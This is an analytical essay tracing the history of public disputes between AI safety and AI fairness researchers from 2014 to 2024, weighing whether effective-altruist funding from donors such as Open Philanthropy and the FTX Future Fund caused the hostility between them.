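Many of these numbers are best guesses. The $400 million for Coefficient, for example, is higher than its own figure of $351 million because the bulletin adds up public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, and so counts a different set of grants. Longview's $350 million is twice what it seems to have moved in the first half of the year. Some money may also be counted twice, when one funder gives to another.

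If the estimates are right, Coefficient provided more than 70 percent of the money from these funders in 2025 and will provide under 60 percent in 2026, even though its own giving will more than double.

How much of the rest counts as effective-altruist money is debatable. Longview mainly advises rich donors, and Open Philanthropy helped fund it in its early years. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also supports animal welfare and work on the possible welfare of AI systems. Both are close to the movement, though neither is in the narrow count. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Jaan Tallinn's money and belongs in the broad count. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns a large stake in OpenAI, and most of its planned giving is for other causes, such as the life sciences. Including it would mean counting a technology company's wealth as effective-altruist money because some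 of it pays for safety research.

The narrow count also includes EA Funds, which has always been small. Its Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. Many went to individuals or new projects, and not all concerned AI. In 2026 EA Funds announced it was closing this fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund, which will mostly make grants of less than $150,000. The new fund starts with about $1 million, slightly less than Open Philanthropy's first AI grant.

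## When did the two sides first attack each other in public?

The earliest known public attacks on people who worried about AI risk date from 2014 and early 2015, before Open Philanthropy had made any AI grants. They came from a roboticist, two philosophers and the chief scientist of a Chinese search company, not from fairness researchers. Most of these critics already thought that talk of superintelligent machines distracted people from more serious problems. The earliest known complaint of this kind from the fairness field is Kate Crawford's op-ed of June 2016.

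The tone of the criticism matters as well as its date, because the claim that money turned the two fields into opponents needs examples of hostility. A writer who disagrees with a claim gives reasons against it, and one who dismisses it says that nobody should spend time on it, at least for now. A hostile writer ridicules the people who hold a view or questions their motives. Most of the early criticism was milder than that.

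### Engineers and philosophers, 2014–2015

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, wrote in the Guardian in the summer of 2014 that the "doomsayers" were wrong. The website Robohub listed his article, *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (2014), on 12 August. On 3 September it posted a further passage, *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (Winfield, 2014). (The singularity is the supposed moment when machines become cleverer than people and begin to improve themselves.) Winfield asks readers to imagine that somebody might invent faster-than-light travel within a century, then describes ways people could misuse it. By the end, he says, readers will want to ban the research and will have forgotten about climate change.

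This is the earliest known version of the distraction charge. But Winfield thought people were neglecting climate change and bioterrorism, which fairness researchers did not study either. Effective altruists did care about bioterrorism, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about twice as much to pandemic prevention as to AI.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a complaint closer to those of AI ethics, though he did not mention discrimination. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) called the idea an urban legend and said the alarm about it distracted people from a problem they already had, which was that they were handing decisions to software that understood nothing. For example, a doctor who overruled a good diagnostic program might soon face a malpractice suit, and people who always relied on such programs would lose the skill to manage without them.

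The most famous line came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the search company Baidu. In an interview listed on 27 February (Siegel 2015, *The case against killer robots*, Splinter), he said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Ng conceded that Mars might one day be overcrowded, and that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he was more worried about jobs and could not see how to do anything productive about evil AI now.

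Ng kept using the joke, and his comments around it became harsher. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he again contrasted killer robots with unemployment at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. A year later, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his view that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the loss of jobs. He had gone from saying in 2015 that evil AI was too remote a problem to work on to suggesting that somebody benefited from the hype, though the report doesn't identify who.

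Some of the early criticism was ordinary disagreement rather than scorn. In The Observer's *Artificial intelligence* (9 February 2015), an AI expert at the University of Bath objected to talk of AI "taking over" but thought it fair to ask whether people could keep regulating themselves, including their AI.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford, was much ruder. His *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, from spring 2015, described the debate as a quarrel between two churches. The Singularitarians believed that superintelligence was likely in the foreseeable future, that it might well dominate humanity, and that people alive now had a duty to prevent it or make it benign. They were opposed by the AItheists, who held that no computer could ever think. Floridi thought both were mistaken, but he mostly ridiculed the Singularitarians.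 He had once found them merely funny, like people in tin foil hats, but after Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk joined them, he called their worry "irresponsibly distracting" and "a rich-world preoccupation".

Floridi makes arguments as well as insults. He says that Singularitarians retreat to the conditional claim that humanity would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared. He agrees, but adds that the trouble would be deeper if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. He also objects that Singularitarians extrapolate from the growth of computing power, although growth that looks exponential often levels off. To illustrate this, he borrows a joke from The Economist, which projected from the rising weight of farmed turkeys that they would be as big as people in 150 years.

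A Singularitarian could reply that a possibility is enough to justify worry when the stakes are very high and the chance is not tiny. Floridi's argument therefore depends on his further claim that true AI is "utterly implausible", which he repeated a year later in his Aeon essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*

Floridi's essay of spring 2015 is the earliest clear case of hostility, months before Open Philanthropy's first AI grant that August. Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute in January, so on the broad count some money was already available. But Floridi mocked Musk for a tweet and did not mention the gift. The money he did discuss was the technology industry's. Google was buying AI companies, and he distrusted anyone with a financial reason to say that thinking machines were close.

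Floridi is harder to classify than Ng because he worked on the ethics of digital technology and could reasonably count as an AI ethicist. If he does, this essay alone seriously weakens the claim that Open Philanthropy's money started the hostility. But the "real evils" he accused Singularitarians of forgetting included famine, terrorism and financial crises, but not biased software. He was also attacking a belief held by celebrities and some philosophers, rather than a rival group of researchers.

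By the end of 2015 the safety side was itself using military language. In *The AI Wars*, a review of the year for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2015) wrote that a battle had begun among "some of the most impressive minds" in the world. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, then gave its annual Luddite Award to the scientists and celebrities who had raised the alarm about AI. In the announcement, quoted in *Ultraintelligent Machines*, the foundation accused them of stirring up "fear and hysteria".

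### The White House workshops

People from both fields took part in four public workshops that the White House helped to organise between May and July 2016. Conn (2016) describes the first two in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, opened the series by arguing that there would be plenty of time to deal with human-level AI later, and that people should concentrate on jobs and privacy. His view shaped the rest of the day's discussion. Crawford spoke about accountability and the difficulty of seeing how black-box software works. At the second workshop, officials described their trouble with biased programs in criminal justice.

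Conn watched all four. That August, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Concrete Problems In AI Safety With Dario Amodei And Seth Baum*, she recalled that researchers had often been "very adamant" that the talks should be only about short-term issues. This puzzled her, because when the same people described their own work, they brought up control, transparency and bias, which would also matter in more advanced systems.

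The organisers included AI safety in the series. The Pittsburgh workshop on 28 June was about safety and control, and followed a technical meeting the day before. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei, then at Google, among the speakers at the technical meeting. Ed Felten, who had spoken at the fairness workshop in Montreal in 2014, now worked at the White House science office and opened both days. The last workshop, Crawford and Whittaker's AI Now symposium, focused instead on the near term. NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* gives its full title, which ended with the words "in the Near-Term".

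The White House published its conclusions in October. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes the White House's judgment that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". If the two fields were competing for the American government's attention in 2016, fairness research won, though safety research had the advantage with private donors.

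### Crawford and the "millions of dollars"

Crawford's op-ed, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", appeared in the New York Times during the workshops. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) quotes its opening at length. Crawford begins with prominent people in technology who call AI a looming threat to humanity's existence. She says that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom "have attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". She then calls the worry "hand-wringing" and a distraction from "the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

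The problems she means are inequalities at work, at home and in the courts, which AI may already be making worse. She writes that developers are building sexism, racism and other discrimination into software that categorises people and targets advertising at them. One of her examples is the risk scores for defendants that ProPublica had investigated a month earlier.

Other critics had said that AI risk distracted people from climate change, unemployment or poverty. Crawford's is the earliest known piece to set it directly against discrimination by AI, and so the earliest in which someone from one of the two fields criticises the other's priorities. It also complains about money. Still, the passage is dismissive rather than hostile, since she calls the warnings a waste of attention but does not say that Musk or Bostrom is acting in bad faith. (The title is more personal.)

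Crawford does not identify the millions. These are the main candidates from before June 2016:

| Money | Date | Amount | Effective-altruist on the narrow count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute | January 2015 | $10 million | No |
| MIRI's appeal to individual donors | 2015 | $0.6 million | No, though many donors probably were |
| Open Philanthropy's share of the Future of Life Institute's grants | August 2015 | $1.2 million | Yes |
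| Pledges to OpenAI by Musk, Thiel and others | December 2015 | $1 billion | No |

Musk's gift fits best because it was in the millions, had been in the news, and paid for research on the danger that he and Bostrom were warning about. "Attracted" is a slightly odd word, since Musk gave both the warnings and most of the money. The pledges to OpenAI were so large that anyone who meant them would probably have written "a billion".

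Effective altruists could hardly have been the main target. Open Philanthropy's grant and MIRI's appeal total only $1.8 million, and some of MIRI's donors may not have belonged to the movement. Open Philanthropy's first large AI grant, for Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, came two months after the op-ed.

A fairness researcher was complaining about money for AI risk before effective altruists were giving much of it. On the narrow count, this weakens the hostility version, though later grants could still have made the resentment worse. On the broad count, the dates fit that version well, since a critic named a donor and mentioned the millions 17 months after that donor gave $10 million.

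Crawford also had some reason to feel the money was going elsewhere. The known foundation and government grants to Data & Society up to 2015 came to about $1.8 million, less than a fifth of Musk's gift.

In October 2016, Crawford took up the subject again with the legal scholar Ryan Calo. Crawford and Calo (2016) argue in Nature that fears about future AI are distracting researchers from the risks of systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms. The article was out by 13 October, when Boing Boing's *AI's blind spot* (2016) summarized it. The "blind spot" is the lack of an agreed way to measure how such systems affect people over time.

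Crawford and Calo describe three usual responses to concern about AI. Companies follow the law and fix scandals as they arise, designers try to build in the values of a product's users, and philosophers and others discuss thought experiments. They count Bostrom's superintelligence as a thought experiment, along with the old puzzle of whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person rather than five, which people had begun applying to driverless cars. Crawford and Calo think it is more important to ask whether a city should spend its money on such cars or on buses, and the trolley puzzle can't be used to answer that.

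They call all three responses valuable but insufficient, a milder criticism of Bostrom than "hand-wringing". They also want an analysis of the whole setting in which people use a system. One of their examples is a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well, except that it advised sending people with asthma home. The hospital had always put such patients straight into intensive care, so its records made them look safe. Asking how the hospital worked would have exposed the mistake, even though checking the program's accuracy on those records would not.

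Crawford and Calo end the article by arguing that governments, foundations and companies should be "investing much more" in this kind of research, and they cite the forthcoming FAT/ML workshop as one of the promising signs. They do not ask anyone to give less to AI safety. The $27 million ethics fund followed three months later.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

In September 2016 Etzioni published a survey in MIT Technology Review that asked 193 fellows of the main American society for AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 who replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent thought it would take more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni treated anything beyond 25 years as too far off to foresee, and concluded that few experts thought AI was a threat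 to humanity.

He also printed some of the fellows' comments. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeats one that called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump. The comment is clearly hostile, and it hints at a financial motive by suggesting that Bostrom's institute existed to find threats. But the speaker was an eminent AI researcher, and nothing connects the remark with fairness research.

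The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They accused Etzioni of an ad hominem attack and objected that he had never asked the fellows whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers that question, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic.

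Russell had taken part in Etzioni's survey and had ticked "more than 25 years", which counted him among the experts who weren't worried. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that one could dismiss climate change by the same reasoning, and that the headline might equally have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. Their argument is stronger, because an expected date doesn't measure the probability of disaster, and someone can believe that a danger is 40 years away and still want to start work on it.

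Etzioni replied on the same page. He still disagreed about many of the details, but he apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump. He said he had written to Bostrom, who had accepted the apology.

Russell had received Open Philanthropy's Berkeley grant by then, so this is an early public quarrel involving someone with substantial effective-altruist funding. The AI researchers involved were arguing about a forecast.

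### Attacks on fairness research

Attacks in the other direction are much harder to find. No clear case is known of a safety researcher publicly attacking research on bias or accountability from 2014 to 2017. When safety people argued back, they argued with AI researchers who doubted the risk.

Responses on LessWrong and the effective altruism forum were often mild. Someone posted Ng's interview on LessWrong under a title in which he "disses" concerns about unfriendly AI, then changed it to *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* after other members objected. One commenter said that Ng "just wants to get work done". Another was more annoyed, and thought that remarks like Ng's made AI risk look like a weird problem for weird people. In *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, a LessWrong discussion of an earlier article by Etzioni, a member blamed their own side for explaining itself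 badly. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the effective altruism forum about a later piece, begins by setting out his arguments point by point.

Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* was more combative. It answered a sceptic's list of AI researchers who were not worried with a list of researchers who were, and argued that the subject was not the kind of controversy that opposing lists might suggest. Dafoe and Russell were sharper still, calling one of Etzioni's arguments "nonsense". None of these writers attacked fairness research.

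Some people on the safety side took fairness problems seriously. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas. Amodei told the Future of Life Institute podcast in August 2016 that such failures had strengthened his interest in safety. He said the software had no information that the label was offensive, and he blamed both the program and its training data. Two months later Crawford and Calo used the same incident as evidence that companies fix problems only after a scandal. The two readings were compatible. Amodei was looking for a better way to build the system, while Crawford and Calo wanted to know why a company was free to test it on the public.

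Safety researchers mostly did not discuss fairness research, and none of the Future of Life Institute's first grants mentioned discrimination in its title. People can resent being ignored as much as being criticized, especially when those ignoring them have more money. Some safety researchers may also have been ruder in conversation and on social media than in their published work.

The earliest known cases, by type, are:

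| | Any critic of AI risk | A fairness researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Winfield, August 2014 | Crawford, June 2016 |
| Dismissal | Winfield, September 2014 | Crawford, June 2016 |
| Hostility | Floridi, spring 2015 | None known by 2017 |

The first row could start as early as May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky published his objections to the Singularity Institute. Effective altruists were therefore disagreeing in print with people who worked on AI risk before most of their later critics did.

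### Baum's two factions

Two camps were already visible by the autumn of 2016. Baum (2016), in a column of 6 October for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described AI experts as "divided" over superintelligence and quoted Crawford's line about distraction. Seth Baum ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and worked on AI safety himself, but he wanted the two groups to stop arguing. He compared a military drone that kills civilians along with its targets to a future superintelligence that attacks people while trying to make money on the stock market. In both cases a machine does harm while pursuing another goal, and the same research might help with both.

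Baum's longer paper appeared online in June 2017. He calls the groups "presentists" and "futurists", and describes the debate between them as "sometimes bitter". His examples are Crawford's op-ed, the White House workshops, Ng's remark about Mars and Etzioni's survey. He calls Crawford's passage representative of the backlash. Her charge was typical, but most of the presentists he discusses had a different reason for making it. They were AI researchers who thought the future too uncertain to study.

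Baum explains the divide without reference to donors. Early AI researchers expected human-level machines fairly soon. When those predictions failed, most of the field turned to narrower problems, and many researchers came to see talk of superintelligence as a threat to their respectability. That attitude was decades old by 2015. According to Baum, the sudden success of machine learning brought it back into the open, along with Bostrom's book and the celebrities who spoke up about it.

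Baum also explains why the futurists could cause offence. Many of them give future lives the same weight as present ones. On this view, if racial bias in sentencing has little effect on the very long run, it matters much less than a small chance of extinction. Baum calls this reasoning harsh, and notes the irony that it rests on the same belief in equality that leads people to oppose racism. This reasoning could anger a fairness researcher even if the person presenting it had no grant.

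He adds that people who think this way weigh advanced AI against other possible catastrophes, such as nuclear war and climate change, rather than against problems with current AI. If donors do the same, this supports Häggström's point that a safety grant does not necessarily take money from fairness research.

Baum proposed a different division, with everyone who cares about AI's effects on society, whether soon or late, on one side and those who build AI for its own sake on the other. He rewrote Crawford's opening paragraph to attack people who celebrate AI as a pure intellectual achievement. He kept the phrase "millions of dollars" but applied it to funding for research on AI itself.

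### The same quarrel in nanotechnology

Baum mentions that nanotechnology had gone through a similar split. He cites Selin's *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007), which describes how people shifted the meaning of "nanotechnology" from grand visions of the future towards things that laboratories could deliver.

In the 1980s the futurist Eric Drexler and his followers used the word "nanotechnology" for tiny machines that might build almost anything and perhaps copy themselves, with enormous benefits and dangers. Physicists and chemists later applied it to any research on structures up to about 100 billionths of a metre across. In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) traced the American field from 1986 to 2005 through interviews, congressional hearings and two decades of newsletters and news stories. They found that the futurists' stories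 had helped to create public and political interest. The US government launched a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, the scientists came to dominate the field, and the futurists ended up on the margins.

The two groups disliked each other. MIT Technology Review wrote of "nanotech culture wars", and The New Atlantis reported that the divide had become "more pronounced and bitter" just as regulators were starting to pay attention. The Foresight Institute, which spoke for Drexler's side, complained that the government had spent billions of dollars but allocated nothing directly to its programme. It also cited a journalist's view that the chemist Richard Smalley, the futurists' leading critic, feared the field would lose its public support if people talked about its dangers.

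The nanotechnology dispute shows that two groups can split over the near and distant future of a technology without effective altruists, whose movement did not yet have a name then. That counts against the idea that their money was necessary. But the dispute also gives the funding explanation some support, because a large new source of money favoured one side and the other side complained about it. The futurists were left out in nanotechnology, whereas in AI they had the generous donors.

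Smalley's criticism of Drexler is closer to Ng's and Etzioni's criticisms than to Crawford's. Smalley thought Drexler's machines were impossible and bad for the field's reputation, and many AI researchers thought much the same about superintelligence. Crawford's complaint was about who was being harmed in the meantime.

### Attempts to close the gap, 2019–2020

By 2019 the division was familiar enough that researchers were writing papers about how to end it. In January 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge published "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI" in Nature Machine Intelligence. They described two camps, called the divide a mistake, and argued for paying more attention to the connections between immediate and distant problems.

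Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further the next year in "Beyond Near- and Long-Term", which argued that the two labels combine four separate questions: whether a researcher studies existing systems or much more capable ones, whether the effects are immediate or distant, how certain they are, and how extreme they would be. For example, someone who studies whether today's recommendation software will weaken democracy over the next 50 years is studying an existing technology, but the effect is distant and quite uncertain. Calling this work "near-term" or "long-term" leaves out most of that information.

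Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of Open Philanthropy's early grantees. ÓhÉigeartaigh ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Cave and Whittlestone were at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which had received a grant from the $27 million ethics fund. If money for AI risk was turning its recipients against fairness research by 2020, it would be surprising for them to have written these papers. The papers are weaker evidence of how AI ethics researchers felt about the funding, because the people who received it had less reason to resent it.

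## When did effective-altruist money become part of the quarrel, and did hostility follow it?

The earliest known attack by a fairness researcher on effective-altruist funding is Timnit Gebru's article in Wired on 30 November 2022. By then Open Philanthropy had been making large AI grants for more than five years. The philosopher Émile Torres had named several of the same donors in July 2021, but Torres was writing mainly about climate change and global poverty, and had come from research on existential risk rather than AI ethics.

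### Google and longtermism, 2020–2021

Gebru's dispute with Google in December 2020 led to a public argument about corporate influence over research and the lack of diversity in the industry. The paper behind the dispute, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", was about large language models, which MIT Technology Review (2020) described as core to Google's business. The magazine also reported that by 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal. The dispute was not about effective altruism, but Gebru later blamed effective-altruist donors for the race to build large language models.

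An early jibe from the safety side came the same month. Häggström looked for attacks on AI ethics by safety people and found few, but he cites a "snide remark" that Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on Twitter on 28 December 2020, in which Yudkowsky put "AI ethics" in quotation marks. Yudkowsky's institute had received money from Open Philanthropy since 2016, though nothing connects the remark with the grants.

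Torres's essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* appeared in Current Affairs the following summer (2021). Torres had spent several months as a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and had since turned against the field. Its target was longtermism, the view that our actions matter most for their effect on the very distant future.

Torres illustrates the view with an example. Suppose that 10²³ people could eventually live in our part of the universe, and that you can either lift a billion people out of poverty today or benefit 0.00000000001 percent of those future people. That percentage is 10 billion people, so a longtermist who considers only the number of people helped should leave the billion in poverty. Torres also quotes a similar calculation by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend longtermism.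 If 10¹⁴ lives are still to come, then lowering the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives.

Effective altruists objected that hardly anyone in the movement would make the trade in the first example, and that someone who cared only about people alive now could still consider AI a serious danger. They also complained that Torres quoted selectively. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four, but leaves out the start of his sentence, "For standard utilitarians".

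Torres mentions money to show how influential longtermism has become. According to the essay, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk gave large sums to the Future of Humanity Institute, and Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, had overseen tens of millions of dollars in funding for the Future of Humanity Institute. Torres quotes Beckstead's 2013 dissertation, which suggests that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country. Torres says this idea supports white supremacy.

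So a hostile critic was naming donors by mid-2021, and Beckstead's grants are effective-altruist money even on the narrow count. But Torres accuses longtermists of neglecting the poor and the victims of climate change, not the victims of biased software.

In January 2022, Gebru criticised AI safety and longtermism together in a series of Twitter posts, quoting a second essay by Torres, published in Aeon. On the effective altruism forum, one member asked for a kind and thoughtful reply because of Gebru's standing in AI ethics. Another thought that people vastly overstated the harms of present technology, and would have been surprised if any credible calculation ranked them above poverty, factory farming or existential risk. Effective altruists usually choose causes by making such comparisons, but this one was unlikely to placate anyone who had spent a career on those harms.

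### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened about a month later, on 28 February 2022, with Beckstead in charge. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could give as much as $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its main donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set out at 20 to get rich so that he could give the money away.

By the middle of the year the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its first public update. AI accounted for 76 of them but only $20 million, or 15 percent. The fund had spent more on the effective altruism movement itself ($34 million) and on preventing pandemics and recovering from catastrophes ($30 million). More than 100 outsiders had their own budgets to give away, and the staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

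The staff resigned on 10 November, and Fortune (2022) quoted their warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), summarising a Reuters report, said that some recipients never received what the fund had promised them, while others tried to return their grants before anyone could order them to.

### Gebru's argument about money

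Gebru's Wired article came out at 7 in the morning on 30 November, 20 days after the resignations. (The Social Science Research Council reposted it on 13 December, so that date also circulates.) OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November too, so the chatbot's release, the most popular explanation for the quarrels of 2023, cannot explain this article. The FTX scandal was a more likely prompt, and Gebru refers to it in her second paragraph.

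Her argument in Wired goes roughly like this:

1. Effective altruists came to believe that preventing an AI apocalypse is the world's most pressing problem.
2. Billionaires in or near the movement committed large sums to preventing it.
3. Much of that money went to companies that are trying to build very capable AI themselves, on the theory that they will make it beneficial.
4. These companies, OpenAI above all, set off a race to build ever larger models.
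5. The models produce hateful text, disinformation and stereotyped images, which do the most harm to marginalised groups.
6. The money has therefore made AI more harmful in the name of safety.

Gebru supports the third step with the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI in 2015 and the $704 million Anthropic raised, most of which she attributes to Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. For the fourth, she cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. She also describes how OpenAI barred users from sharing realistic faces made with its image software, then dropped the rule after a newer competitor, StabilityAI, called such restrictions "paternalistic". For the fifth, she cites Galactica, a scientific language model whose public demo Meta withdrew after three days because researchers had got it to write articles on the benefits of eating crushed glass.

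Gebru adds that the movement's money reaches students and academics. Effective altruists pay for recruitment on campuses and help teach AI safety at universities such as Stanford. The FTX Future Fund sponsored a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, that advertised $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. Gebru had never seen prizes of that size in any academic discipline.

Gebru's complaint differs from Kate Crawford's in 2016, which was that warnings about superintelligence drew money and attention away from present harms. Gebru says that the money itself causes present harms, so her argument would hold even if every dollar spent on AI safety would otherwise have gone to causes unrelated to AI.

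It does require the broad count. Gebru names seven donors: Musk, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, Peter Thiel, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Ben Delo. Only Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were each the main source of money for one of the three funders in the narrow count. She doesn't mention Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI, which equaled 3 percent of the original pledge. The money for Anthropic was invested in the hope of a return, so it belongs at least as much to the history of technology companies as to the history of philanthropy.

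The fourth step is the hardest to establish. Google was already developing large language models for its own commercial reasons, as Gebru knew, and a race might well have started without OpenAI. But some people in AI safety agree with her about OpenAI and criticise Open Philanthropy's grant for the same reason.

A member of the effective altruism forum reposted the article and proposed a database of "misinformation" about the movement. Readers gave the proposal a negative score, and it drew only three comments. One commenter called it a waste of time to rebut "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces". The proposer replied that journalists attacked effective altruists because nobody stopped them, like bullies picking on the smallest children in a playground.

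The writer of the third, more thoughtful comment thought Gebru was wrong to say that the donors' financial interests had captured safety research, but that she made a good case about existing systems. The writer suggested that the best way to disprove her main charge would be to work on the problems she had raised, such as AI's energy use and the treatment of the workers who label its data. The writer also would not have minded if companies had kept language models in the laboratory. Nobody in the discussion answered the claim that the donors had helped to start a race.

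### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI developers to stop training anything more powerful for six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, the paper's four listed authors, responded on 31 March.

They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so people can recognise it, and pointed out that they had made similar ones in 2021. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their view that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues instead that people and companies are already doing harm with automated systems, so regulators should concentrate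 on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

The four authors described the institute as longtermist and said the letter did not surprise them. In that passage they criticised its vision of a future with space colonies and trillions of digital people, rather than its donors. Reporters supplied the financial details. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* noted that the Musk Foundation had given the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other donor it listed. The money that could be identified was Musk's, as it had been in Crawford's op-ed seven years earlier.

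On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, which had received a grant from Open Philanthropy the year before, published a second letter, a single sentence asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of AI Now, called the threat a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" (quoted by Häggström). In late June an editorial in Nature told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, also cites a Washington Post article from the following week that called the risk purely hypothetical.

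Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, collected nine such complaints, five of them from June, for an essay that December. Two came from executives at AI companies, Aidan Gomez of Cohere and Nick Clegg of Meta, who had commercial reasons to dislike talk of extinction. People outside AI ethics were therefore also making the distraction charge, and may always have been.

### Politico's reports

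Journalists brought Open Philanthropy itself into the quarrel in the autumn. On 13 October, Brendan Bordelon, who covered technology lobbying for Politico, reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He wrote that the wider network might be "boxing out other worries" and helping leading AI companies with which it had ties. Fortune (2023) repeated the story four days later and described the influence as covert. Bordelon went on to write a series of articles on the subject.

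This complaint fits the narrow count better than any other complaint about money. Bordelon named the grant-maker, the purpose and the recipients, whereas Gebru had moved between philanthropists, investors and conference speakers. The charge was also more plausible than the same charge about donations, because a foundation can increase its budget but a congressional session has limited hours. But an outside donor was paying the fellows, so an office could take one on without giving up a staff member who worked on discrimination.

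If the fellows were crowding out other worries, they had only limited success. At the end of October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote "Gender Shades", called it quite comprehensive. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the complaint better. Of its four discussions of risk, three concerned extreme dangers and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that international and national processes were already dealing with matters such as bias.

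### The TESCREAL paper

Gebru and Torres published their paper on TESCREAL in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that they needed it because the same people kept turning up in different movements, and listing every ideology each time they mentioned someone like Bostrom had become unmanageable. Gebru was mainly interested in the connection with eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

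The paper traces the desire for human-level AI, and the hope of a utopia built on it, back to eugenics through these movements. It treats the donors as believers themselves, so money explains how the ideas spread but not where they came from. The paper therefore supports the funding explanation less strongly than its hostile account of effective altruism might suggest.

Häggström thinks the paper deliberately inflames the conflict. His clearest example is a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who said that being replaced by a digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Gebru and Torres left out the last 14 words, in which Hinton added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. Häggström also objects that they spend page after page linking their opponents to discredited ideas such as racism, a practice he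 calls "grievance archaeology".

Häggström takes one part of the case more seriously. In a podcast interview, Torres argued that even safety people who want to slow AI down share roots with those who want to speed it up, and will join them once they think the technology is under control. Häggström used to find such an alliance absurd. But he concedes that the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction and then kept racing, which is roughly what Torres would expect.

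### Who attacks whom?

Häggström found that calls for the other side to keep quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had begun his essay expecting each side to accuse the other of stealing attention. Safety people were annoyed at being told that talk about extinction is harmful and should stop. They almost never told him that they were annoyed by what ethics researchers do.

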